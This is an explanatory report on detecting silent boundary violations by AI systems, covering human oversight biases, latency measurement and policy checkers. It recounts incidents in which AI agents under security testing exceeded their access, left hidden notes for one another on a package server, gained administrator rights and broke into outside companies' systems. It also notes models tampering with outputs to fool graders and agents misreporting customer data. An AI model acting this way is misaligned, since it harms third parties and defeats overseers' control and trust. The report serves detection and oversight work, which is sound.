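# Detecting silent boundary violations by AI systems whose outputs look normal

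## What a silent boundary violation is and why it is hard to notice

Organisations that use AI systems set limits on them, such as files the system may not open, networks it may not reach, checks it must run before it acts, and decisions it must leave to a person. Each limit is a boundary, whether it is a written rule, a technical permission, a label on a document or an instruction to the system. A silent boundary violation happens when the system crosses a boundary, no error appears, and the visible output looks normal. The opposite is a loud failure, such as a crash, an outage or an error message, which people notice without having to search for it.

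This can happen in an ordinary exchange. Suppose an employee of a furniture company asks the company's AI office assistant when the warehouse lease ends. The assistant replies politely that it ends on 30 June 2028 and that the landlord needs six months' notice. Both facts are correct and appear in a facilities handbook open to all staff. They also appear in a folder of letters between the company's lawyers and the landlord. That folder has the sensitivity label "confidential", a tag that other software is meant to obey, and company policy forbids the assistant to read it. The assistant took the facts from the letters, but the employee notices nothing wrong and goes back to work.

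The core of such an assistant is a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write plausible continuations of its input. The model alone has no information about a furniture company's lease, so engineers connect it to other software. In the retrieval step, a search program finds passages in the company's documents that match the question and adds them to the model's input. Engineers may also give the model tools, which let it request that the software open a file, query a database or send an email. The software carries out the request and returns the result. People usually call a system an agent when it takes many such steps in a row without asking anyone in between. In the lease case, the fault could simply be that whoever built the search index copied the text of the letters but not their labels.

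The episode leaves a trace, an ordered record of the run that includes the instructions, the retrieved passages, the tool calls and their results, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. The document store may also keep an audit log showing which account opened which file and when. Some organisations run a monitor, a program (often itself a language model) that reads traces and flags suspected violations.

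### Where the evidence lies

Sometimes the evidence is in the output. If the assistant had added that the landlord disputes the repair bill, a reader could have recognised the violation immediately, provided they knew that only the confidential letters mention the dispute. Other readers would have seen a helpful extra detail.

In the first version of the case, the output contains no evidence of the violation because the handbook gives the same date. The evidence is in the trace, where the retrieval step lists a file from the legal folder. To notice the violation, someone has to open the trace and know the policy.

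A violation is harder to notice when the trace lists only "letter_0417.pdf", because the software never fetched the file's label. Every step then looks routine, and someone can find the violation only by comparing the file name with the document store's register of labels. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a similar problem in customer service, where agents process a request based on a customer's unverified claim. The booking tool runs any correctly completed request, and the policy exists only as a document that the model is instructed to follow. The operator therefore sees a clean transcript even though the database is wrong. This pattern accounted for 78% of the failures on one benchmark's airline tasks. To detect the breach, the operator would have to check the customer's real status, which the agent never looked up.

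A trace can even look like proof that an agent complied when it did not. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested how 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data from another) respond to plausible mistakes. Eleven of them answered at least one mistake as if the request had been valid, for instance by ignoring a filter with the wrong name. Those APIs served scientific databases, but if a search ignored a filter meant to exclude confidential files in the same way, the trace would show the filter in the request, a success code in the response and confidential files in the results. Entries in a trace can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web-browsing agent to order a pizza. One participant read in the agent's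 log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

An organisation can therefore find a violation only if it looks where the evidence is. If it checks quality by sampling answers, it cannot find the lease violation, however careful its readers are. If it reads traces, it can find a violation only when the trace contains the relevant fact. To find other violations, it needs a source that the AI system did not write, such as the store's audit log, the label register or the customer database.

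### Why a crash gets noticed and a fluent answer does not

When software crashes, other software can detect an error code, a timeout, or a process that no longer responds. The crash also leaves the task unfinished, so the person who asked for it calls the help desk.

None of this is present in the lease answer. The document store returned the letter when requested, so every operation technically succeeded and there was no error to catch. The work was completed satisfactorily, and the employee has no complaint. The company's lawyers, who do have an interest in the boundary, took no part in the conversation and do not know it happened.

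Language models make errors even harder to notice because they can turn them into prose that looks normal. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents in a single personal-assistant system over eight weeks. In one of them, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the day's news items should have been. The model downstream turned the error text into a confident industry analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Every automated test passed. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures, while unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code, caught close to none. These figures are rough because they come from one system, and its own operators classified the incidents. But they suggest that such systems rely heavily on a person noticing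 that something reads oddly, and in the lease case nothing does.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared loud and silent failure directly. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but 43 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result stayed in the code.

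A visible failure did make participants more attentive, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The defects were also coding errors, not boundary violations. If anything, an office worker would be less likely to notice a problem, because participants could reopen the full list of requirements at any time, while an employee asking about a lease does not have the access policy on screen.

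### The precedent in distributed systems

Engineers faced this problem well before language models. A distributed system is a program that runs on many computers but appears to its users as one service, such as a database spread over a hundred machines. These systems have guarantees about their behavior, which engineers call semantics, such as keeping three copies of each file or deleting a temporary entry when the client that created it disconnects. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) studies what happens when a system violates one of these guarantees and keeps running without an error signal.

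They drew 1,922 tickets from the issue trackers of nine widely used systems, including Cassandra, Kafka and MongoDB, and judged 747 of them to be potential failures in live use. On average across the systems, 39% of these were silent, ranging from 20% to 57%. They then analysed 109 silent failures in depth, 45% of which developers had given one of the two highest priority levels. In one case, ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate, kept the entry of a client that had crashed, and other programs kept trying to contact that client. Another case is close to a boundary violation in the sense used for AI systems. Administrators could set the file system HDFS so that folders pass their access permissions down to their contents, but HDFS masked the inherited permissions anyway.

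Lou and colleagues found that in 87% of the failures, the system broke a promise stated explicitly in the documentation, the interface description or the user's own settings. In 73% of cases, at least one existing test covered the broken promise, but the tests tended to check for one past bug in one set-up, and the failure appeared only with particular timing or settings, or when one of the machines failed. In 40% of cases, the system kept the promise at first and broke it later, so a single check at the start would have missed the failure.

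In 34 of the tickets, users described how they discovered the failure. In all 34, they had noticed indirect signs, either harmless errors in other requests (32%) or oddities in logs, files or the speed of other tasks (68%). One group found directories that should no longer have existed. The study could include only failures that somebody eventually found, a limitation noted in the paper, so it gives no estimate of how many went unnoticed.

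Some of this applies well to AI systems. The documentation in the study was written for people and no machine could check it, and the same is true of a policy that tells an assistant in English what not to read. Writing the promise as an automatic check seems to help. MongoDB runs many such checks in live use and stops when one fails. It had the lowest share of silent failures, though it is only one system and other things may explain the result. Lou and colleagues built a tool that derives rules from old tests, and it detected six of seven later failures. In a follow-up, *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (2025), checks derived from test code detected 15 of 20 reproduced failures. The analogy is weaker in another respect, because a database bug tends to recur under the same conditions, whereas a language model can follow an instruction on most runs and fail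 to follow it on one. In Wu's system, a program broke because the model occasionally left out a line of a format it normally followed.

### Why people miss violations even when they look

People over-rely on automated aids, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies of aviation and monitoring tasks, with automation that was not AI, in which users overlooked problems the system did not flag and also acted on its wrong advice. Overlooking unflagged problems is the habit that matters for silent violations, because users take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. The report also cites a randomised experiment on AI use, with 2,784 participants doing an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

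Not all studies find this bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that did and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work, while several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in what they were judging. But experts can still miss most errors. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

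People can miss silent defects even when they make an effort to check. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks. In 23 of those tasks the extra effort was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but did not recognise it. Participants had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects that stayed in the code, so low confidence was not a reliable warning sign.

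Fluency can also make a statement seem true. In an experiment by Reber and Schwarz, described in *Processing of veracity cues*, people saw true and false statements in ink that was easy or hard to read against the background. They judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true. However, *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* notes that researchers have linked fluency both to readier acceptance and to closer scrutiny. With AI outputs, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that users trust fluent, extensive and human-sounding answers more, and that its participants missed some errors even though they knew the purpose of the experiment. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people agreed with 78% of a model's wrong answers and 67% of its right ones, a gap it attributes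 to the deliberate choice of hard questions.

All of these experiments test whether people believe something false, but the lease answer is true. Fluency therefore makes the boundary violation harder to notice only indirectly, because a clumsy answer might have irritated someone enough to check the trace.

People who open the trace can still miss errors. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the agent than before. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so these findings are tentative.

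People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. In the experiments that started this line of research, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect also occurs in professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common, according to the trade article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners and drivers among those affected, and calls the effect stubborn.

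What changes is the standard of proof people apply, and a little arithmetic makes this clear. Call the catch rate H (the share of real targets that a person flags) and the false alarm rate F (the share of harmless cases that the person flags). With z converting a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before flagging anything, is

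c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A reviewer who catches 93% of targets and wrongly flags 7% of harmless cases has a d′ of about 2.95 and a c of 0. If the catch rate falls to 70% while d′ stays the same, c rises to about 0.95 and the false alarm rate drops below 1%. The reviewer can still distinguish targets from harmless cases as well as before, but now misses more than four times as many targets. Colleagues may well mistake the drop in false alarms for good judgement.

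Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion when targets are rare (a standardised effect of 1.80) but no reliable change in sensitivity. The studies used letters, shapes, objects, simulated baggage and medical images, so applying the result to AI transcripts is an extrapolation. There are reasons to expect a smaller effect with transcripts. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after each trial whether they had been right, and transcript reviewers seldom get such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, rarity had the reverse effect, and people began to count more things as the rare kind. The pooled data also show signs that small studies with striking results were more likely to be published.

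Adding reviewers may not solve this problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment with people who label AI training data, explains why. Labellers who all see the same long run of harmless cases tend to miss the same rare ones, and a majority vote does not correct errors that the voters share.

### What does not count as a boundary violation

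A wrong answer is not in itself a boundary violation. If the assistant had read only the handbook and given the year as 2027, it would have made a mistake while staying within its limits. The invented crisis at Hugging Face that Wu describes is also a false output that crossed no limit. An error can be a violation too, as when an airline agent cancels a booking that policy forbids it to cancel. But a team that measures only whether answers are correct will score the lease violation as a success.

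A boundary violation also requires a limit that somebody set. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of what goes wrong between people and agents, instead counts an agent as violating a boundary when it goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. That definition covers real grievances that a narrower one leaves out, such as an agent tidying a whole inbox after a request to find one email. It is hard to use for detection, because a user's understanding is rarely on record and a reviewer needs something fixed to compare the trace with. It also fits the lease case poorly, because the employee got the date they asked for, and the company, not the employee, had closed the folder.

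A violation doesn't require intent. Lou and colleagues defined silent violations for databases, which have no motives, by asking only whether the system broke a guarantee while it kept running normally. The same test works for an assistant. The same confidential letter can end up in the same trace because an index has no labels, a filter has a misspelt name, a model lost track of an instruction in a long conversation, or a model worked around the instruction to finish its task. The cause matters a great deal for the repair, but in every case the assistant read a file that the company had closed to it.

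## Measuring how long violations go unnoticed

When a company discovers that its assistant has been reading off-limits files, news reports, company statements and industry surveys can differ by months on how long this went on, because they do not all measure between the same two dates.

### Six dates, and the clocks between them

In the furniture company example, now with invented dates, the assistant first reads one of the lawyers' letters on 2 March. On 9 April a lawyer sees the assistant's account in a list of who opened the legal folder, and assumes that someone was updating the search index. On 4 May a colleague who knows the policy sees the same list and reports a violation. An administrator removes the folder from the index on 6 May. The company tells the landlord on 20 May and describes the episode publicly on 15 September.

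| Date | What it marks | Days since the first violation |
|---|---|---|
| First violation | The system first crosses the boundary | 0 |
| First signal | Evidence first reaches a person or sets off an alert | 38 |
| Recognition | Someone responsible understands that it is a violation | 63 |
| Containment | The violation can no longer continue | 65 |
| Notice | The organisation tells those affected | 79 |
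| Public disclosure | Outsiders can learn of it | 197 |

Detection latency is the time from the first violation to recognition, which is 63 days here. A log entry that nobody reads does not count as a signal, because otherwise any company with thorough logs could claim to have had a signal within a second.

The gaps have different causes. The company went 38 days without a signal because nobody was looking at the folder. It lost another 25 days because the first person to see the evidence misread it. A new alert would not have helped with the misreading. The delay before the company told the landlord had nothing to do with detection.

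Reports often combine the time a developer takes to notice a violation with the time it takes to disclose it. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing got past access restrictions on a statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), this happened on 18 June, and OpenAI became aware of it on 11 August and notified the agency on 10 September. The headline gave the delay as three months, which combines the 54 days before OpenAI knew about the breach with the 30 days it then took to notify the agency. Another developer that also took 54 days to notice, but notified the agency a day later, could report a delay of 55 days and appear much better at detection.

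A badly chosen start date can also make the measured latency too short. If the furniture company counted from its first signal, it would report 25 days instead of 63.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, during internal security tests. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives the times of many of the events to the minute.

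The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that had no internet connection for many tasks. The agents could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages. In most training and test settings, OpenAI intended its agents to work without contacting one another. The July tests measured how well a model can exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran them without its usual safeguards to see the model's full ability.

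| Date (2026, UTC) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote the first known unplanned file to the package server | – |
| 12 May | Left the first note for other agents | – |
| 26 May | First reached the internet through the server | Around this date an internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | – |
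| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | An alert fired; responders traced the activity to a test run, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July | An alert fired on 5 July; responders found the administrator access and took the server offline |
| 6–7 July | – | OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online and resumed the tests |
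| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems | – |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | An alert fired at 12:03; responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face and told the company |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

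The server processed the first notes as ordinary requests. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for fetching packages, and they used it to leave files for one another. In the 12 May note, an agent asked whether anyone could upload a file that it needed for its task but could not reach.

People saw parts of this early on. OpenAI does not explain how the internal team interpreted what it saw in late May or whom it told. After the alert on 27 June, responders correctly worked out that agents were using the package server both as an improvised message board and as a way into the network, but the on-call staff let the run continue. Agents had gained administrator rights the evening before, and responders did not find evidence of this until July.

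On 5 July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

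How long the violation went unnoticed depends on what counts as recognizing it. Counting from the first note, the internal team saw something after about 14 days, responders described the message board after 46, OpenAI opened a security incident after 54, and the alert that stopped the tests came after 68. The answer is 46 days if responsible people only need to know what the system is doing, but 68 is closer if they must also understand that it has crossed a limit that matters.

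Other starting points give different delays. The internet access that began on 8 July had lasted eleven and a half days when the alert came on 19 July. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible about nine days after the break-in began. The alert came on the same day as the attack on OpenAI's research systems. The incident can therefore be accurately described as detected within hours or as undetected for more than two months.

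A company that reports only its detection latency leaves out the time between an alert and the first steps to contain the violation, which also matters. Five and a half hours passed between the alert at 12:03 on 19 July and the first steps to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, and took control of the machine that hosted the package server.

The dates do not always follow the order in the furniture company's table. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it had anything to disclose. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own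 investigation. Hugging Face had therefore noticed the break-in within five days, while OpenAI, which held the agents' traces, took nine.

### What the outage revealed and what it missed

The outage is a useful comparison because it was the only obvious failure. The server went down late on 4 July. By 19:50 UTC on 5 July, at most about a day later, responders trying to restore it had found unusual activity and opened a security incident. They presumably knew the server was down well before then. The outage also exposed a silent violation, since the agents had by then held administrator rights for nine days.

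But responders concentrated on what had broken. They blocked the route to administrator rights, removed the shared login from new runs and rebuilt the server, which unintentionally erased the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents regained internet access through a different weakness in the same server. This time nothing crashed, and they kept that access for more than ten times as long as the interval between the outage and the security incident.

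This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because the agents caused the outage by overloading the server, which accidentally made a silent violation loud. If they had sent fewer requests, their administrator access might have continued unnoticed, and the case would have no loud event for comparison.

This case shows that a violation can continue for weeks after people have seen evidence of it, and that fixing a visible failure can leave the silent one in place. But a single case cannot show how long such violations usually last. This one is public because it ended in a break-in at another company, and a quieter case would not have led to a 37-page report.

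Outsiders have also checked only part of the timeline. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The dates for May and June, which include the missed warnings, come from OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

OpenAI's monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, did not cover these tests. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, cutting the eleven and a half days to little more than two. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

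### Five other incidents

Few other incidents have a published timeline, and none is as complete. Two of them involve Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents and email. In one, a bug let Copilot summarise emails with a "confidential" label that should have blocked its access. In the other, Copilot could summarise a file without leaving the usual entry in the audit log.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth, older incident.

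The Australian case became public on 23 September, when SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the prime minister's announcement. In October CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, warned that AI agents had entered live systems at Indian organisations. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026), the agents read confidential records, and developers were still assessing the systems involved.

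| Incident | Known dates | Missing clocks | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot label bug | Microsoft dated its detection to 21 January 2026 and began a fix in early February; press reports followed on 18 February | First violation, first signal, date the fix reached every customer | Unclear whether Microsoft or a customer |
| Copilot audit-log gap | The researcher Zack Korman found it on 4 July 2025; Microsoft fixed it on 17 August; Korman published on 19 August | First violation, first signal, notice to customers | Outside researcher |
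| Anthropic's evaluation runs | Earliest violation in January 2026, others from April; review began on 23 July and found three incidents by 24 July, a fourth in August; Anthropic stopped all cyber tests on 23 July, sent notice of the first three on 27 July and published them on 30 July | First signal, exact start days, notice and disclosure dates for the fourth | Developer; the two organisations it first reached had noticed nothing |
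| Services Australia access | Violation on 18 June 2026; OpenAI aware on 11 August; notice on 10 September; public on 23 September | First signal, containment | Developer |
| Indian firms in CERT-In's warning | Press reports of the warning on 16 October 2026 | Every clock before public disclosure | Developers |

Detection latency can be calculated for only two of the five rows, because the others lack either a first violation or a recognition. It was 54 days for Services Australia. For Anthropic, it was roughly three to four months for the earliest of the first three incidents and between six and eight months for the one from January. The 44-day interval for the Copilot audit-log gap runs from discovery to repair, and Copilot could have been leaving files out of the log long before Korman looked.

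News accounts differ on how many of the Indian firms failed to notice the access. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) reports that none of the firms detected it and that the developers disclosed the incidents after internal reviews. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports only that most of the firms were unaware of it.

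In the last three rows, no victim is known to have noticed before the developer did. These cases became public because developers went through their own records, so they don't show that victims of AI agents rarely notice. A company that spotted the intruder itself would probably have recorded an ordinary hack by unknown people, as Hugging Face might have done if OpenAI had never made the connection, and the case would not be in the table.

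The dates of recognition also cluster in July and August, because developers had started looking and not because the violations had become easier to see. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found the Australian access during a wider review of misbehaviour in training. The latencies therefore partly measure how long developers took to start looking. If they had started a month later, the latencies would probably have been about a month longer.

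### How this compares with ordinary intrusions

Security firms have long measured dwell time, the time human intruders remain undetected. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, publishes a median each year. For investigations in 2025 it was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired at foreign companies.

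IBM's yearly survey gives much larger numbers. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the 602 breached organisations surveyed took a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. Headlines usually cite the total of 247 days, which isn't comparable to Mandiant's 14 because Mandiant stops counting at detection.

Even the 183-day figure is 13 times Mandiant's. One likely reason is that IBM reports a mean and Mandiant a median. Five intrusions that last 2, 5, 14, 60 and 834 days have a median of 14 and a mean of 183, because the longest case pulls the mean up. The samples also differ, since Mandiant counts targeted attacks that it investigated itself, while IBM's figures come from interviews with breached organisations. Without the underlying data, nobody can tell how much of the gap each difference explains.

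The AI incidents fall inside this range. OpenAI's 46 or 68 days and the 54 days in the Australian case are well above Mandiant's overall median and well below its figure for espionage. Anthropic's January incident lasted longer than the espionage median. These delays are odd because, unlike spies, the agents mostly did not work hard to stay hidden. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tampered with their outputs to deceive the automated graders, but saw little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the violations went unnoticed mainly because no one was looking.

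How long a human intruder goes unnoticed also seems to depend on who reports the intrusion. An article reposted on longform.social gives Mandiant's median time to discovery as nine days when the organisation found the intrusion itself and 25 days, almost three times as long, when outsiders told it. Mandiant's clients first found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outside party in 34%, and heard from the attackers in 14%. The attackers' share was 44% in ransomware cases, where the attacker wants payment.

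The available figures suggest that silent violations last far longer than crashes. OpenAI opened a security incident within about a day of its outage, while the silent violations with known dates lasted from eleven days to more than six months. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. A loud failure is by definition one that people notice without searching, so its detection time is bound to be short. The count also begins when the service goes down, although the underlying fault may be older. If the count for OpenAI's outage starts when agents gained administrator rights, detection took nine days.

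Some silent violations don't last long. The alert on 19 July came on the same day as the activity that triggered it, and half of the intrusions in Mandiant's data were discovered within about two weeks. The evidence supports the claim that silent violations can last for months when nobody searches for them. It doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how long they last on average or how many times longer they last than a crash, and the way such data are produced makes an average hard to obtain.

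### Why the averages mislead

Every figure so far leaves out the violations that nobody has found, including the hardest to find. The figures make recent violations look quickly detected, because one that began last month can appear in the data only if someone found it within a month. Start dates can also be hard to establish, because the evidence of when a violation began may be gone.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that two violations begin at a company on the first day of every month for a year. One takes 10 days to find and the other takes 200, so the true average is 105 days. On 31 December the security team averages everything found so far. All 12 short violations are on its list, but only six of the long ones, those that began between January and June. The team calculates

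(12 × 10 + 6 × 200) / 18 ≈ 73 days.

Now suppose that the company deletes its logs after 90 days. When the team finds a long violation, the oldest surviving entry is 90 days old, so it writes down 90 instead of 200. The average becomes

(12 × 10 + 6 × 90) / 18 ≈ 37 days.

The company would report about a third of the true figure even with correct arithmetic. If a third violation also began each month and continued without anyone ever finding it, the reported average would still be 37 days, and the team's list would hold only half of the year's 36 violations.

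Mandiant found that intrusions involving stealthy malware called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so many of the affected organisations could no longer tell how the intruder had got in. OpenAI's start date is also only the earliest its investigators could confirm. The first agent-written file they found, from 20 April, is three weeks older than the first note.

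IBM's sample also misses recent breaches that took a long time to notice. According to Alston Privacy, it covers organisations that had an incident between March 2025 and February 2026. If an intruder entered a company in January 2026 and the company first noticed this autumn, it could not have reported the breach to IBM in time.

A better search can make the reported average worse. Suppose the company in the example had kept all its traces and searched them thoroughly on 31 December. It would find the remaining 18 violations, which had been running for 30 to 364 days, and its average would rise from 73 days to 120. Its detection would have improved, but a manager who saw only the average would think it had got worse. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where a wider search added an incident three months older than any on the first list.

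This makes trends hard to interpret. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* notes that IBM's combined time to identify and contain a breach rose by 2.5% after five years of improvement. Organisations may have become slower, or more of them may have found old intrusions. Mandiant attributes the rise in its own median to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, a change in the kind of intrusion it investigated.

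The bias can also run upwards. Suppose that an auditor visits the example company on a random day and looks only for violations in progress. A 200-day violation is 20 times as likely to be under way that day as a 10-day one. The average full length of the violations the auditor finds is then

(10² + 200²) / (10 + 200) ≈ 191 days,

which is almost twice the true figure. Anyone who quotes a latency should therefore also explain how the violations came to light.

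Grouping violations by the date they began removes part of the problem. If the company in the example counts only those that began from January to June, each has had at least 200 days to be noticed. The list then has six violations with short latencies and six with long ones, and the average is 105 days again. A real team does not know its longest latency in advance, so it can only report a limited figure, such as the share of known violations from the first half of the year that it recognised within 200 days. It can also give the start of a violation as a range, from the date the faulty permission took effect to the oldest surviving trace of its use.

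Grouping does not account for violations that nobody ever finds. Standard survival statistics can handle known cases that have not yet ended, but an undetected violation leaves no record to include. To estimate how many are missing, a team can plant harmless violations at known times and count how many go unreported, although real violations may be harder to spot.

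## Turning a policy into checks on each step

Someone can recognise a violation only if they know exactly what the system was not allowed to do. Company policies often leave this vague, because companies write them for employees, who can ask a colleague what a rule means. A program that searches thousands of traces needs each rule restated as a test with a definite answer.

### From a sentence to a test

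Much of the research on this, like the example here, uses a set of simulated tasks called τ²-bench. An agent serves customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. Afterwards, the benchmark mainly compares the database with what it should contain. In the airline tasks, described earlier, the booking tools carry out even requests that the policy forbids.

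Slightly simplified, the airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, or later if they have travel insurance. To test this rule, a team has to settle three things:

- **The action** is the tool call that the rule governs, here `cancel_reservation`.
- **The condition** is what must be true when the agent makes the call. The booking must be less than 24 hours old or include insurance.
- **The facts** are the values that decide the condition, each with a source the agent did not write. The booking time and the insurance are in the reservation record. A customer's remark that they booked this morning is not good enough, and neither is the agent's own summary.

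The test is then only a few lines long. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, give similar code for the 24-hour part.

```
check cancel_reservation(id):
    booking = read_record(id)
    if booking is missing or incomplete:
        return CANNOT_TELL
    if time_of_call - booking.created_at < 24 hours:
        return ALLOWED
    if booking.has_insurance:
        return ALLOWED
    return VIOLATION
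```

Tests need the answer CANNOT_TELL because a test that returns ALLOWED whenever a record is missing will miss violations without anyone noticing. A test that crashes can do the same. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* let the agent's call go ahead if they crash, so that a bug does not hold up customers, but they also record the error. Without that record, a broken check would look the same as one that found no violations.

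A team can run the test before each cancellation and block any that fail, or run it on stored traces to find past violations. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) compared the two uses of their own checker on 2,975 tool calls and got the same decision every time. To check old traces, the team needs the facts as they stood at the time, because a contact who was an active client in March may have left by June.

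Writing the test also forces a team to settle questions that the policy leaves open. The airline's policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking, but it doesn't say whether one "yes" can cover several changes. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found that 66.3% of the changes made by an agent running a small open model broke the policy on the strict reading, while 36.8% of the same changes broke it on the more permissive reading, which accepts confirmation for a batch. Whoever owns the policy has to choose between the readings, because a programmer's guess can nearly double the number of violations counted.

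### Why a correct result is not enough

Checking only the final result is much easier than checking each step, but it can miss violations because an agent can break rules along the way and still leave the database in the right state. It does catch a wrongly cancelled booking if someone knows what the database should contain, but a live service has no such reference version.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a corrupt success. They ran three models on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A language model judge then checked each successful run for six faults: breaking the policy, misdescribing it, misreporting data, failing to do what the agent said it would do, ignoring the customer's wishes and leaving a question unanswered. Any one fault made the success corrupt. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, and so were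 78% of Mistral-Large-3's successes on the airline tasks. The researchers read all 131 airline runs the judge had marked corrupt and confirmed 124.

In one of these cases, a customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade and the agent charged $209 to the customer's gift card. The benchmark gave full marks because the upgrade itself was correct. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent retrieved a profile that listed the membership as "regular", then passed the case to a human colleague with a note describing the customer as a Gold member. The agent also got full marks, because it had changed nothing in the database, but the colleague might well have paid compensation because of the note.

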